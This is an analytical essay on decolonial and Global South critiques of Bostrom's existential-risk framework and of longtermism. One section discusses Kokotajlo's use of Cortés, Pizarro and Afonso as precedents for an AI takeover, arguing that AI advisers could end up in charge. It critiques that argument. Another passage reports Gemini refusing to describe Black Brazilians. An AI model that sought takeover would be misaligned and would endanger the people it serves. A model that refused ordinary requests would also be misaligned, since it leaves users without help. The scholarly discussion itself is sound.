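Whyte quotes an estimate by the scholars Heather Davis and Zoe Todd that 50 million Indigenous people died in the Americas because of colonisation. Historians disagree about how many people lived there before 1492, so any figure is uncertain. Fifty million would be about a tenth of the world's population at the time. Disease probably caused most of the deaths, and war, forced labour and hunger caused many others.

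Placing the conquest on Bostrom's grid requires deciding how badly it harmed its victims and how much of humankind it reached. The harm was clearly terminal for the nations that disappeared, but the survivors are harder to classify. Bostrom also calls a harm terminal if it permanently cripples its targets, and Whyte describes his people as living with "dramatically curtailed collective agency", which is close to Bostrom's wording. But Whyte also describes Indigenous nations that write climate plans and block coal terminals, and these nations are plainly not finished. The grid has no good place for a people that survived without recovering what it had lost.

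Scope is easier to judge, because Bostrom reserves "global" for risks that affect the whole of humankind, and most of humankind lived outside the Americas. The conquest was therefore local and, for many peoples, terminal, which puts it in the same category as the genocide of a single small nation. It would remain in that category even if every person on both continents had died, because neither the number of deaths nor their permanence makes a local catastrophe global.

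The remaining way to call the conquest existential is to argue that it permanently reduced the potential of humanity as a whole. Joshua Schuster and Derek Woods make a similar argument about genocide in *Calamity Theory* (2021), a short book on the philosophy of existential risk. In its first chapter, *Endgame Philosophy*, they closely read Bostrom's 2002 and 2013 papers. They argue that people who commit genocide want to remove some ways of being human from the earth forever, which fits Bostrom's words about lost potential. They cite Hannah Arendt, who wrote that totalitarian movements wanted to transform human nature and used concentration camps as laboratories for doing so.

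Whether this argument works depends on what "humanity's potential" means. The conquest did not obviously reduce that potential if it means knowledge, technology and an eventual future in space, but the loss was large and permanent if it includes the variety of languages, religions and ways of living. Bostrom's definition allows either reading, though his interest in posthuman futures suggests the first. Schuster and Woods also argue that any genocide bears on the whole species, because it shows that nothing in the human condition stops people from destroying one another. This is less convincing, because it shows that many groups could become victims, but not that one genocide endangers everyone.

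Schuster and Woods think the definition has also narrowed what the field reads. Bostrom had complained that the Scopus database listed 900 papers on dung beetles and fewer than 50 on human extinction. They repeated the search in March 2020 and found 2,103 papers on dung beetles, 100 on human extinction and 7,166 on genocide. They saw no evidence that Bostrom, or almost anyone else in the field, had learned from Indigenous responses to genocide. Although paper counts don't measure how much attention a subject deserves, these show that researchers interested in how societies end had overlooked a large literature.

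In their third chapter, *The Existential Roots of Existential Risk*, Schuster and Woods object to the word "existential". For philosophers such as Simone de Beauvoir and Frantz Fanon, existence meant the lived experience of particular people, including what sexism and racism do to them. Schuster and Woods conclude that reducing existential risk makes sense only as a response to concrete suffering, such as the suffering colonialism caused. In this sense, the conquest was existential. But people would still need a term for a disaster that leaves nobody alive, and Schuster and Woods accept that the dangers on Bostrom's list are serious.

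### The "mere ripples" remark

Bostrom's defenders can reply that "existential" describes how far a disaster reaches and whether anyone can undo it, not how bad it is morally. On this definition, calling a disaster non-existential does not imply that it is mild. Bostrom says much the same about endurable risks.

But this reply covers only part of what Bostrom wrote in 2002. After calling past wars and epidemics "mere ripples", he added that they "haven't significantly affected the total amount of human suffering or happiness" or decided the long-term fate of the species. The claim about long-term fate fits the reply because it concerns scope and permanence, but the claim about suffering concerns how much these events mattered. It may be defensible as arithmetic, since 50 million deaths are one in every 2,000 if about 100 billion people have ever lived. Almost any disaster looks small against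 a large enough total, though, and this calculation leaves out the survivors, many of whom spent their lives in forced labour.

Schuster and Woods find the same habit in Bostrom's 2013 paper, which includes a graph of world population since 1900. Bostrom writes in the caption that the Spanish flu, two world wars and the Holocaust "scarcely register". Whether a disaster shows up on a graph depends on whose population it counts. The Holocaust would appear as a collapse on a graph of Europe's Jewish population, as would the conquest of the Americas on a graph of the population there from 1492.

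Another weakness of the 2002 passage is that it lists smallpox among the disasters that "our" long experience has taught us to manage by trial and error. When smallpox reached central Mexico in 1520, the people there had no experience of it. They faced a new danger against which they had developed no defences, much as Bostrom says everyone does with existential risks. Humanity as a whole may have learned from smallpox, but many of the people it killed never had the chance. This history supports the critics' main point better than the accusation that Bostrom was callous does. It also supports Bostrom's warning that people cope badly with unfamiliar dangers.

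So the reply successfully defends the definition but not the remark about suffering. Bostrom did not need that remark, because his argument for a separate category depends on there being no second chance.

### The end of whose order?

Syed Mustafa Ali, who teaches computing at the Open University in Britain, was one of the first to apply decolonial theory directly to AI risk. His article "White Crisis and/as Existential Risk" (2019) begins with Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion who used the term "Apocalyptic AI" for popular books in which robotics researchers predict that people will move their minds into machines. Geraci argued that these predictions closely resemble Jewish and Christian prophecies of the end of the world. Ali agrees about the resemblance but objects that Geraci almost entirely ignores race.

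Ali uses "the world" to mean the global order that Europeans built after 1492, with the West at its centre, so the end of the world can mean the end of that order. He calls a time when White people feel that others threaten their dominance a "White Crisis". One example is the period that produced Lothrop Stoddard's *The Rising Tide of Color*, a White supremacist tract of 1920. Ali thinks another began in the years before he wrote, and he interprets the Brexit vote and the election of Donald Trump as responses to it.

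Ali then argues that Europeans have repeatedly redrawn the line between themselves and everyone else. They first contrasted Christians with heathens, and later White people with non-White people, whom they regarded as less than human. In his account, now that non-White people are winning recognition as fully human, transhumanists, who want to use technology to surpass human limits, propose a new rank above the human. He calls this repeated redrawing "algorithmic racism", using the algorithm as a metaphor. He concludes that talk of existential risk from AI should be seen at least as a rhetorical strategy for maintaining White dominance.

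As part of his evidence, Ali traces Apocalyptic AI back to Joachim of Fiore, a twelfth-century monk who divided history into three ages and identified the Muslim ruler Saladin as an Antichrist. Columbus shared some of Joachim's beliefs and hoped to free Jerusalem from Muslim rule. Ali also points to who speaks for the field. In March 2017, the British edition of *Wired* introduced a group of people working on existential risk as "Earth's Guardians" who were "Here to Save Us", with a photograph of six White Europeans.

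Ali claims that White Crisis contributes to transhumanism and makes it seem urgent, not that it is the sole cause. Even this weaker claim needs evidence he does not give, such as evidence that concern about AI rises and falls with racial anxiety. He also treats the hope of becoming more than human and the fear of AI as parts of one outlook. Bostrom holds both, but people who want nobody to build superintelligence are not trying to create a higher rank for themselves. Ali (2024) continues this work in *AI and/as Racialised Political Theology*, which treats the supposed existential risk from AI as a form of that theology.

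In a 2020 article in *International Relations*, Audra Mitchell and Aadita Chaudhury made a related argument about catastrophe writing in general. They argued that well-known authors confuse the end of a White-dominated order with the end of the world, and propose plans for recovery that would rebuild that order. They contrasted this writing with futures imagined by Black and Indigenous authors and other authors of colour. Joo and Sudhinaraset, introducing a journal issue on planetary catastrophe, similarly suggested that panic about the end of the world rests on the assumption that the "first world" is ending.

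One of Mitchell and Chaudhury's examples led to a sharp dispute. In a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a 2008 book that Bostrom co-edited, the economist Robin Hanson discussed how a small group of survivors might rebuild civilisation. A hundred people could not run an industrial society, so he thought they might have to start again with hunting and gathering. He suggested stocking a refuge with "real hunter-gatherers and subsistence farmers", who would need the discipline to wait there peacefully until it was safe to leave. Mitchell and Chaudhury wrote that he was "quite literally" proposing to imprison and enslave people of colour so that whiteness could regenerate.

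In *Bizarre accusations*, Hanson answered that he meant hiring such people with their consent. He added that he didn't much care about their race, and asked how repopulating the world with people of colour would promote whiteness. He is right about the main charge, since nothing in the passage Mitchell and Chaudhury quote proposes force. The passage is more open to the milder criticism that it lists people together with their tools as things to stock, does not mention what they might want, and assumes that survivors would and should climb from foraging through farming back to industry. Their complaint about that assumption was reasonable, but their accusation of slavery drew attention away from it.

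Critical theorists also disagree about whether apocalyptic thinking is harmful. *Apocalypse from below* counts Mitchell and Chaudhury among the green thinkers who believe it leads to authoritarian and discriminatory policies, but notes that other political theorists have recently defended it. Chipato and Chandler also question the alternatives, warning that Indigenous and Black visions of the future can slip back into the modern ways of governing people that their authors want to escape.

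### Conquest as a precedent

Some people who warn about AI use colonial history as evidence for their own case. In a 2010 television series, Stephen Hawking said that a visit from aliens might go as badly for humans as Columbus's arrival did for Native Americans. He was not talking about AI, but in the 2014 article quoted earlier, he and his co-authors compared advanced AI to a superior alien civilisation that announces it will arrive in a few decades.

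Daniel Kokotajlo worked the comparison out in much more detail in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020), written for AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI. He wanted to know whether a small force with only modest advantages could defeat much larger opponents, and he looked at three cases:

- **Hernán Cortés** landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, and within about two years he and his allies had taken the Aztec capital.
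- **Francisco Pizarro** entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers and took its emperor hostage.
- **Afonso de Albuquerque** seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal between 1506 and 1513, usually with about a thousand European soldiers.

Kokotajlo argues that better weapons cannot fully explain these victories. If Cortés had given all his equipment to 500 local warriors, trained them and left, he doubts they would have conquered Mexico. He thinks the invaders were also better at strategy and diplomacy, and he guesses this came from experience, since Spain and Portugal had already conquered places overseas. He does not claim the invaders were more intelligent, and he calls their enemies "pretty smart". He concludes that an AI takeover would not require miraculous technology. One side in a human conflict might win with the help of AI advisers, and those advisers might end up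 in charge.

A commenter objected that Spain had succeeded mainly because of disease rather than strategy. The commenter noted that Europeans conquered most of Africa only in the late nineteenth century, although many African societies had no better technology than the Aztecs or Incas. Africans had some immunity to the diseases that devastated the Americas. Kokotajlo first added a caveat that such conquests happen in times of chaos. He withdrew it after reading three long history books, and in a talk that June, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he said that his overall opinion had not changed.

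Kokotajlo's best answer is Afonso, who succeeded without the help of a plague or a civil war. But Afonso wanted only ports, not whole empires. In the two cases where Europeans did bring down empires, epidemics were spreading. The three cases therefore do not show that a small force can take over a large state without some disaster weakening it first. Kokotajlo's own figures also make it doubtful that the forces were small. In the final assault on the Aztec capital, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and at least 80,000 local allies, whom the Spanish later betrayed. The case is therefore more useful as a warning to anyone who expects to benefit from helping a powerful newcomer against a rival than as evidence that a few people can defeat millions.

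Critics see in such comparisons a coloniser's fear of being colonised. The literary scholar Stephen Arata called this "reverse colonisation" in a 1990 essay on *Dracula*. The clearest early example is H. G. Wells's *The War of the Worlds* (1898), in which Martians invade England and Wells asks readers to remember what Europeans had done to the Tasmanians. Davis and Todd, whom Whyte quotes, describe colonialism as a shockwave and suggest that people are anxious about the planet today because the shockwave has finally reached the nations that started it. Wells wrongly believed that the Tasmanians had been wiped out; their descendants live in Tasmania today. His mistake illustrates Whyte's complaint that stories about the end of a people tend to leave out the survivors.

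Defenders can accept that readers in colonising countries have such fears and still use the history as evidence. Conquest shows that a large gap in power can be disastrous for the weaker side, whoever the stronger side is. This is a reasonable use of the history, and it does not imply that the conquerors were superior. But the comparison makes it harder to treat the conquest as a minor event in human history. People who think it is one of the best available guides to an AI takeover have reason to study it closely, above all from the point of view of those who lost.

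### The robot revolt as a slave revolt

The word "robot" comes from a play about forced labour, Karel Čapek's *R.U.R.*, first performed in Prague in 1921. The word derives from the Czech *robota*, the unpaid work that serfs owed their lords. In the play, an island factory makes artificial people and sells them worldwide as cheap workers, and governments later buy them as soldiers. A visitor, Helena Glory, wants to free them and persuades a scientist to make them more like humans. The robots then rebel and kill everyone except Alquist, a builder they spare because he works with his hands as they do.

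Louis Chude-Sokei, a scholar of Black literature and music, places stories of machines that rebel in the history of Atlantic slavery. In *The Sound of Culture* (2015), he argues that ideas about race and ideas about machines developed together. Slaveholders treated enslaved people as tools that could work and obey, and writers later imagined machines as slaves that might rebel. In Herman Melville's story "The Bell-Tower" (1855), a mechanical bell-ringer kills its inventor. The story's epigraph compares the forces that people harness to enslaved Black people plotting revenge.

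Melville's epigraph makes the connection explicit. Čapek's play is a less clear case, because the word "robot" came from serfdom in central Europe and audiences have often taken his robots for factory workers. Chude-Sokei's argument is more convincing as an account of the origins of American stories than of all stories about robot revolts.

These stories also differ from the argument that AI could cause human extinction. Čapek's robots rebel after a scientist has made them more human, and an audience may feel that they have a right to. The machine in Bostrom's example calculates decimals of pi and has no grievance. The difference affects what people should do. If AI systems were mistreated workers, keeping them under control would be wrong and freeing them might remove their reason to rebel, but if their goals conflicted with human survival, freeing them would make them more dangerous.

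## AI as a present threat to survival in the Global South, 2020–2025

Scholars also used colonial history to describe AI systems already in use. In *Decolonial AI*, Mohamed, Png and Isaac (2020) took Quijano's idea that coloniality outlasts colonial rule and applied it to software. They sorted their cases into oppression, exploitation and dispossession. Shakir Mohamed and William Isaac worked at DeepMind, a London laboratory that had set out to build AGI, and Marie-Therese Png was at the University of Oxford.

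The term "algorithmic oppression" describes how automated systems help keep one social group below another. For example, hate speech detection software has classified the everyday language of Black and queer people as toxic, so it can silence people it should protect.

Algorithmic exploitation occurs when companies take unfair advantage of people, often those already marginalised. Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy, tested its tools in Nigeria's 2015 election and Kenya's 2017 election, partly because data protection laws there were weaker than in Britain. Mohamed and colleagues call this "ethics dumping", the export of harmful practices to poorer countries or vulnerable groups. They say the company meant to use the tools later in American and British elections. The dates only partly fit, since Kenya voted after both the Brexit referendum and Donald Trump's election.

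Algorithmic dispossession occurs when policies concentrate power, assets or rights in the hands of a minority. At the G20 summit in Osaka in 2019, India, Indonesia and South Africa refused to sign a declaration on international data flows because they did not see their interests reflected in it. Richer countries had largely set the terms, but big developing countries were able to refuse them.

Mohamed and colleagues warn against reducing the world to North and South, or to the powerful and the oppressed. Several of their cases, such as the experimental policing software that fell hardest on Black residents of New Orleans, come from rich countries. They also discuss the 2017 Asilomar principles, an early set of AI guidelines that focused on autonomous weapons and the safety of AGI. They call both issues critical, but object that the principles leave out the fact that such risks first affect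 conflict zones in developing countries. Their objection is about priorities, and they do not try to redefine "existential".

### The claim of equal magnitude

A year later, Aditya Singh and Daniel Vale went further in *Existentially Adverse Outcomes from AI in the Global South*, an essay for the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI. Singh and Vale, then doctoral students in Edinburgh and Leiden, claim that people in the Global South already face, or will soon face, risks from AI "of equivalent magnitude and moral significance" to those others predict from superintelligence.

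Singh and Vale begin with the "one-hit knock-outs" people tend to imagine, such as asteroids, nuclear war and a machine that turns on its makers. Drawing on Karin Kuhlemann, they say that some risks attract interest because they are "sexy", meaning that they are easy to picture, start suddenly, involve technology and fall neatly within one academic field. The harms that worry Singh and Vale have none of this appeal, and addressing them means confronting the global economy. The essay ends by calling far-off apocalypses a distraction, a claim that became much more prominent in 2023.

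Critics describe three kinds of harm. Countries in the North build weapons with autonomous functions and use them mainly against people in the South. As automation becomes cheaper, northern companies will stop sending work abroad, and former colonies may lack the welfare systems to cope. AI also increases demand for minerals and produces electronic waste, and poor countries with weak environmental protection will bear most of the damage.

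Singh and Vale also argue that the pursuit of capital already causes in the South the destruction people fear from a superintelligence. They note that Bostrom counts the failure to reach "technological maturity" as a loss, and interpret this as a fear of no longer being able to accumulate capital. Their reading has some basis, because Bostrom defines technological maturity partly by economic productivity and control over nature. But a society could use that productivity to feed everyone or give people more free time, so the definition does not commit him to capitalism.

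### Hazard, vulnerability and exposure

Singh and Vale take much of their reasoning from Liu, Lauta and Maas (2018), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, who brought ideas from the study of natural disasters into the study of existential risk. They write risk as a product:

Existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

A hazard is an external source of danger, such as an earthquake. Vulnerability is a weakness in the society it strikes, such as badly built houses. Liu and colleagues write that "a hazard is what kills us, and a vulnerability is how we die." By exposure they mean that the two come into contact, as when people build those houses in an earthquake zone.

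This formula expresses the idea that all three factors matter, though nobody can calculate anything with it because its terms have no units. On this view, even a fairly small shock can bring down a fragile society. Liu and colleagues make an exception for extreme hazards. If a physics experiment made our part of space uninhabitable, better institutions would not help.

They also classify vulnerabilities by where they come from. Some are part of being alive, like the need for food and air. Others result from omission, such as not building a defence against asteroids, or from negligence, such as centralised electricity grids that a solar flare could disable. Governments create some on purpose, as when an intelligence service finds a flaw in important software and keeps it secret for later use. Laws and institutions can do little about the first kind but a great deal about the rest.

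The approach has reached international policy. *What could go wrong?* describes a 2023 report from the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction on hazards that could combine with vulnerabilities and exposures to cause a global catastrophe. Experts considered 302 hazards, and the report listed ten.

Liu and colleagues largely accept Bostrom's account of which outcomes would be existential, but they think his field has studied too few of the routes to them. Singh and Vale borrow the formula but change whose survival is at stake. In the original, humanity as a whole has to collapse or lose its future, while in their essay it is enough that vulnerable populations in the South do. The formula supports their point that the same hazard can be survivable in a rich country and deadly in a poor one, but it sets no minimum size for the group affected, so it does not support calling the second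 case existential in Bostrom's sense.

### Weapons

The military harm was the best documented of the three in 2021, but much of the evidence concerned drones in general, not AI. Singh and Vale cite a 2012 report on civilian casualties from drone strikes in which people chose the targets. Their most striking case is Libya, where a UN panel reported in 2021 that weapons able to find targets without a data link had pursued retreating forces. The panel did not establish that these weapons had killed anyone while acting on their own. The weapons were made in Turkey, which complicates the claim that the North tests its inventions on the South.

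In an investigation published in April 2024 by the Israeli-Palestinian magazine *+972*, six Israeli intelligence officers said that a program called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants, and that officers often spent about 20 seconds on a target before approving a strike. The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants and said that analysts checked each target. Gaza's health ministry had counted more than 65,000 deaths by the autumn of 2025, but no public evidence shows how many resulted from strikes that relied on Lavender.

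Some of the heaviest use of military autonomy has been in Europe. Since 2022, both sides in the war in Ukraine have used drones that can steer themselves towards a target after losing contact with their pilots. Singh and Vale were right that AI would help to kill people in the South, but the South is not the only testing ground. An army that used AI to destroy a people would cause a harm that is terminal but local in Bostrom's terms.

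### Work lost and work created

The economic harm was mostly a forecast. Singh and Vale quote commercial estimates that call centres used chatbots and other AI less than 10 per cent of the time before the pandemic and could use them 35 per cent of the time by the end of 2021. They conclude that such changes would probably leave "large portions of local populations" without an income, and give the Philippines as an example.

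This did not happen. The Philippine outsourcing industry grew from about 1.3 million workers in 2020 to about 1.8 million in 2024, according to its trade association. It employed only a few per cent of a workforce of more than 40 million, so its collapse would have been severe for the families and towns that depend on it but would not have threatened the survival of the population. AI systems have improved greatly since 2024, so the earlier growth does not guarantee that these jobs are safe.

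AI has also created work in the same countries, but it is often badly paid. Muldoon and Wu (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Colonial Matrix of Power*, compare this work with the racial division of labour that Quijano described. The best AI jobs are in a few technology hubs, mostly in the West, while workers in poorer countries label images, sort text and check AI output. Many of these workers have no employment contract and earn a small sum for each task.

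The best-known case is in Kenya, where Sama, a San Francisco company, employed people to label harmful text so that OpenAI could teach ChatGPT to avoid it. The workers read descriptions of child sexual abuse, murder and torture in nine-hour shifts, and some said the work had left them mentally scarred. Muldoon and Wu, drawing on a journalist's investigation, report that the workers earned between $1.32 and $1.44 an hour after tax. The minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi was $1.52, but minimum wages are normally stated before tax, so the comparison overstates the gap. Sama says it has lifted 50,000 people in East Africa out of poverty.

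That contract ended in 2022, so its pay rates are not a guide to the whole industry today. Facebook moderators at Sama did similar work. In medical reports filed with a Nairobi court in December 2024, a psychiatrist diagnosed post-traumatic stress disorder in more than 140 former moderators who were suing. Because the figure covers only people in the lawsuit, it does not show how common the condition is among moderators, but it does show serious injury on a large scale. By 2025 AI companies were also hiring doctors, lawyers and programmers to assess their models, many of them in the United States and at many times the Kenyan rate. This is close to the division of labour that Muldoon and Wu describe, though differences in qualifications explain part of the pay gap.

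Muldoon and Wu do not call these conditions a threat to survival, and they are right not to. Their evidence also weighs against the 2021 forecast by Singh and Vale, who feared that northern companies would no longer need southern workers. Muldoon and Wu object instead to the terms on which companies employ those workers. Both problems can exist at once in different industries, but the remedies differ, since a Kenyan labeller needs better pay and psychological care while a redundant call-centre worker needs another job.

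Muldoon and Wu also write about whose knowledge goes into AI. About 45 per cent of the pictures in ImageNet, which researchers around the world have used to train and test image recognition, came from the United States, compared with 1 per cent from China and 1.2 per cent from India. *Generative artificial intelligence and the risk of technodigital colonialism* (Cambraia and Pyrrho, 2025) gives an example from Brazil, in which researchers asked Google's Gemini in Portuguese to describe white people and Black people at work and at leisure. Gemini described the white people but declined to describe the Black people, replying that it was only a language model. A caution filter may have caused the refusal, but the result still left out much of Brazil's population and resembles the older habit of treating European experience as the human norm.

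### Mines, waste and electricity

Singh and Vale wrote most of their environmental section in the future tense, predicting that AI "will likely" harm the South most. The damage from electronics in general is well established. Muldoon and Wu report that Africa supplies 60 per cent of the world's tantalum, a metal used in electronic components, and that mining in the Democratic Republic of Congo has polluted water and degraded ecosystems. But phones, cars and ordinary computers also need these minerals, so AI accounts for only part of the demand.

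Peng Wang and colleagues estimated in 2024 that generative AI could add between 1.2 and 5 million tonnes of electronic waste over the decade to 2030. The world produced about 62 million tonnes from all sources in 2022 alone. AI is therefore making an existing injustice somewhat worse, and protecting the people who live near the dumps will require dealing with waste from all electronics.

AI's energy use is growing quickly. Muldoon and Wu repeat a widely quoted estimate that a single language model produced as much carbon as five cars do over their lifetimes. The figure is misleading because it refers to an unusually energy-intensive automated search through many possible designs, and training a single model at the time emitted far less. The exaggeration hardly matters now because the industry has grown so much. The International Energy Agency estimated that data centres of all kinds used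 about 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity in 2024 and would use roughly twice as much power by 2030. Most of them are in the United States, China and Europe, so the immediate strain on power and water falls there, but poorer countries are more vulnerable to the climate change these emissions worsen. AI's share of global emissions contributes seriously to that harm, though most of the harm would occur without AI.

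### In what sense existential?

Each of the three harms affects far fewer people than extinction would. A defender of Singh and Vale could reply that the comparison should take probability into account, because these harms are real and extinction is only possible. The result then depends almost entirely on how likely extinction is. If AI has a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone, the expected loss is 80 million lives, far more than anyone has attributed to AI in the South. If the chance is one in a million, the expected loss is 8,000 lives, and the present harms may well be greater. Singh and Vale do not give a probability, so they have not shown that the magnitudes are equal.

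Their claim about moral significance is stronger, and it doesn't depend on how many lives are threatened or on calling the harms "existential". The people who suffer these harms mostly did not choose the technology and gain little from it, while identifiable companies and governments cause the harm and could stop. Many people think such injustice creates a duty to act even when another problem threatens more lives.

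Singh and Vale use "existential" in Bostrom's sense once. His 2013 classification of existential risks includes "flawed realization", in which humanity reaches technological maturity but in a way that is "dismally and irremediably flawed". They suggest that a future with safe superintelligence should count as flawed if humanity reached it through ecological collapse and widespread misery in the South.

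This is the best argument in the essay because it relies on Bostrom's own categories, applied consistently. One of the "shrieks" he lists is rule by the few people who control the first superintelligence. If they left most of the world in poverty forever, the outcome would fit his definition even if no machine escaped control.

A flawed realization must be "irremediably" flawed, so misery that lasts for a century and then ends would not count as one, though it would be a terrible injustice. Singh and Vale do not explain why the misery would be permanent. They could argue that superintelligence would give its owners enough power to prevent any later redistribution. Extinct species and drowned islands would also remain lost. But whether such losses ruin humanity's future as a whole depends on what humanity's potential includes, as it does for the conquest of the Americas. In *Endgame Philosophy*,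 Schuster and Woods call Bostrom's standard for an existential danger "unnecessarily high".

### Collapse by accumulation

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh connects social harms to existential risk without lowering the standard for what counts as existential. She distinguishes two routes to existential catastrophe. On the decisive route, a superintelligence causes an abrupt disaster that kills everyone or ruins humanity's prospects. On the accumulative route, many smaller disruptions weaken society over time, until some event triggers a collapse from which it cannot recover. She compares this to climate change, in which many minor emissions add up to a major effect.

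She illustrates the accumulative route with an imagined crisis in 2040:

1. AI systems spread personalised propaganda and convincing fakes until people can barely hold a rational public debate.
2. Criminals break into household devices and use them to attack power grids and communication networks. Governments, including democratic ones, keep their citizens under constant surveillance, and people begin to censor themselves.
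3. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. The richest 0.1 per cent control more than 70 per cent of the world's wealth, and the global economy has split into American and Chinese blocs.
4. An AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents.
5. Financial markets that were already unstable crash, and riots follow. Years of disinformation have destroyed the trust that governments would need to restore order.
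6. AI systems in hospitals and communication networks make more errors under the strain, which deepens the crisis.
7. Governments are too busy with emergencies at home to help each other. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and civilisation may collapse for good.

The formula from disaster studies fits this story well, because the first three steps make society more vulnerable and the fourth is the hazard. A less vulnerable society might have got through the same blackout.

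Kasirzadeh says that once society is fragile enough, a modest disturbance could bring it down, but the disturbance in her example is a simultaneous attack on three continents. That would be a catastrophe in any society, so the example doesn't show how much the earlier harms contribute to the collapse.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 spread from one region and disrupted economies everywhere. This explains why a crisis might become global, but not why it would be permanent. The pandemic reached almost every country, and their economies recovered. Connections between countries can also help, as when one with working factories sends equipment to another. The last step of her argument meets Bostrom's definition only if survivors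 could not rebuild over centuries, and she gives no reason why they couldn't. Her weaker claim, that accumulating harms could cause a global catastrophe short of permanent collapse, is much easier to defend.

She also answers the complaint that nobody could track so many interacting harms. She considers the complexity a strength of the model because it reflects how societies work, and she argues that researchers could develop simulations and look for early warning signs. That research programme is reasonable but has yet to produce results. She leaves open how to set the thresholds beyond which social harms endanger everyone. Until someone can set them, almost any harm could count as a step towards collapse, and a government would not know which to tackle first.

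Kasirzadeh recommends central control of advanced AI for decisive risks, with international monitoring like that for nuclear weapons. For accumulative risks, she recommends that many bodies monitor separate sectors and share their findings, as financial regulators do. A safety researcher who worries only about extinction, but accepts that both kinds of risk could lead to it, has a reason to study disinformation and unemployment.

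Kasirzadeh's account gives the South only part of what Singh and Vale ask for. It still treats existential risk as a risk to humanity as a whole, so a local harm counts as existential only if it contributes to global collapse. The injuries of Kenyan data workers probably do not, and neither would mass unemployment in a country too small to disturb world markets.

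## The ethics of longtermism under attack, 2021–2022

The injuries of Kenyan data workers matter whether or not anyone calls them existential. How much they matter compared with a small chance of human extinction is an ethical question. Longtermists start from the number of people who could live in the future. In 2021 critics began to argue that this reasoning gives people reasons to neglect those alive today, and perhaps to harm them.

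### Bostrom's arithmetic

Critics often quote a calculation from *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, the 2013 paper in which Bostrom tried to show how much a tiny reduction in existential risk is worth. His most cautious version leaves out space travel and artificial minds:

1. The Earth stays habitable for another billion years, and a billion people live on it at any one time. Together they live for 10^18 years.
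2. If a normal life lasts about 100 years, that makes 10^16 lives, or ten million billion.
3. One millionth of one percentage point is a probability of one in a hundred million, or 10^−8.
4. Reducing the risk of losing all those lives by that much saves, on average, 10^16 × 10^−8 = 10^8 lives.

The result is 100 million lives, or, as Bostrom puts it, a hundred times the value of a million lives. By this reasoning, a donor should choose such a reduction in risk over saving a million people for certain.

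His larger estimate, which includes minds that run on computers, is at least 10^54 years of experience, or 10^52 lives of ordinary length. He gives this estimate only a 1 per cent chance of being correct, which leaves 10^50 expected lives. He then supposes that someone reduces existential risk by one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point, or 10^−20. The product is 10^30 lives, but the paper gives the value as a hundred billion times a billion lives, or only 10^20. A reader asked about the discrepancy on an effective altruism forum, in *Help me understand this expected value calculation*. The corrected figure is ten billion times larger but supports the same conclusion, so the premises matter far more than the exact numbers.

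Bostrom states those premises openly. He assumes that a life usually has positive value, that two similar lives have twice the value of one, and that it makes no difference when a life takes place or whether the person already exists. Many people reject the last assumption. They think it is good to make people happy, but not to create extra happy people. In his doctoral dissertation, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, the philosopher Beckstead (2013) accepts that the longtermist argument fails if they are right, and spends a chapter arguing that they are wrong.

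Rejecting the assumption also creates a problem for critics. Energy and transport policies affect who meets whom, and therefore which children are born. Most people living on a hotter planet in 2200 would never have existed under different policies, so a strict version of the critics' view implies that today's emissions did not make them worse off. Anyone who wants to protect future generations from climate change needs a less strict version.

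### Torres's two essays

Torres, who uses the pronoun "they", had published a book defending the general longtermist idea in 2017 and had spent some months as a visiting scholar at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. After self-publishing a short critique of longtermism, they made a fuller case against it in *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”*, which the magazine Current Affairs published in July 2021. That October, in *Against longtermism*, Torres called longtermism "quite possibly the most dangerous secular belief system in the world today".

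The July essay begins with climate change. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a major donor to research on existential risk, had said that climate change would not be an existential risk unless warming ran out of control. Torres traces this opinion to longtermism. In *The Precipice* (2020), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of existential catastrophe at 1 in 1,000 from climate change and 1 in 10 from AI. Ord and Bostrom accept that warming could do great harm, but in ranking risks they give little weight to harms from which humanity recovers. Bostrom once described a recoverable collapse of civilisation as "a giant massacre for man, a small misstep for mankind". Torres replies that this is no comfort to people in the Maldives, who may lose their country, or to the 18 million people whom climate change may displace in Bangladesh by 2050.

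Torres also thinks longtermism appeals to rich people because it supports what they want to believe. Torres quotes billionaires who play down climate change, but the quotations cannot show whether longtermism formed these men's opinions or merely suited opinions they already held.

Their more serious charge is that the arithmetic could justify atrocities. Häggström, who takes existential risk seriously, had raised this worry in *Here Be Dragons* (2016). He imagines the head of the CIA telling the US president that an unidentified lunatic, at an unknown location in Germany, is building a doomsday weapon and has a one-in-a-million chance of wiping out humanity. A president who took Bostrom's arithmetic literally might destroy Germany with nuclear weapons. Even with Bostrom's smallest figure, a one-in-a-million chance of losing 10^16 lives means ten billion expected deaths, far more than Germany's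 population of a little over 80 million.

Defenders objected that Torres had left out important qualifications. Torres quotes Bostrom as making existential risk "priority number one, two, three, and four", but Bostrom was describing what standard utilitarians should conclude. In 2013, Bostrom also called his maxipok rule a rule of thumb at best, because there are moral ends other than preventing existential catastrophe. Torres also quotes the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill as writing that one can often ignore an action's effects over the first 100 or even 1,000 years, a remark from a 2019 draft that they dropped from the 2021 version. Torres gets a figure slightly wrong too, writing of 10^54 conscious beings where Bostrom has 10^54 years of experience. Torres is right about what the arithmetic would imply if nothing else counted, but few longtermists make that claim.

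Torres accepts concern for the future and holds that people matter equally whenever they live, but objects to treating the creation of ever more people as a duty. Torres also objects to Bostrom's picture of humanity's potential, which includes settling space and running vast numbers of minds on computers. Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru later connected that picture with eugenics. The July essay also describes pressure on dissenters. Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, two researchers in the field, independently made the same complaint that December.

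### Beckstead on rich and poor countries

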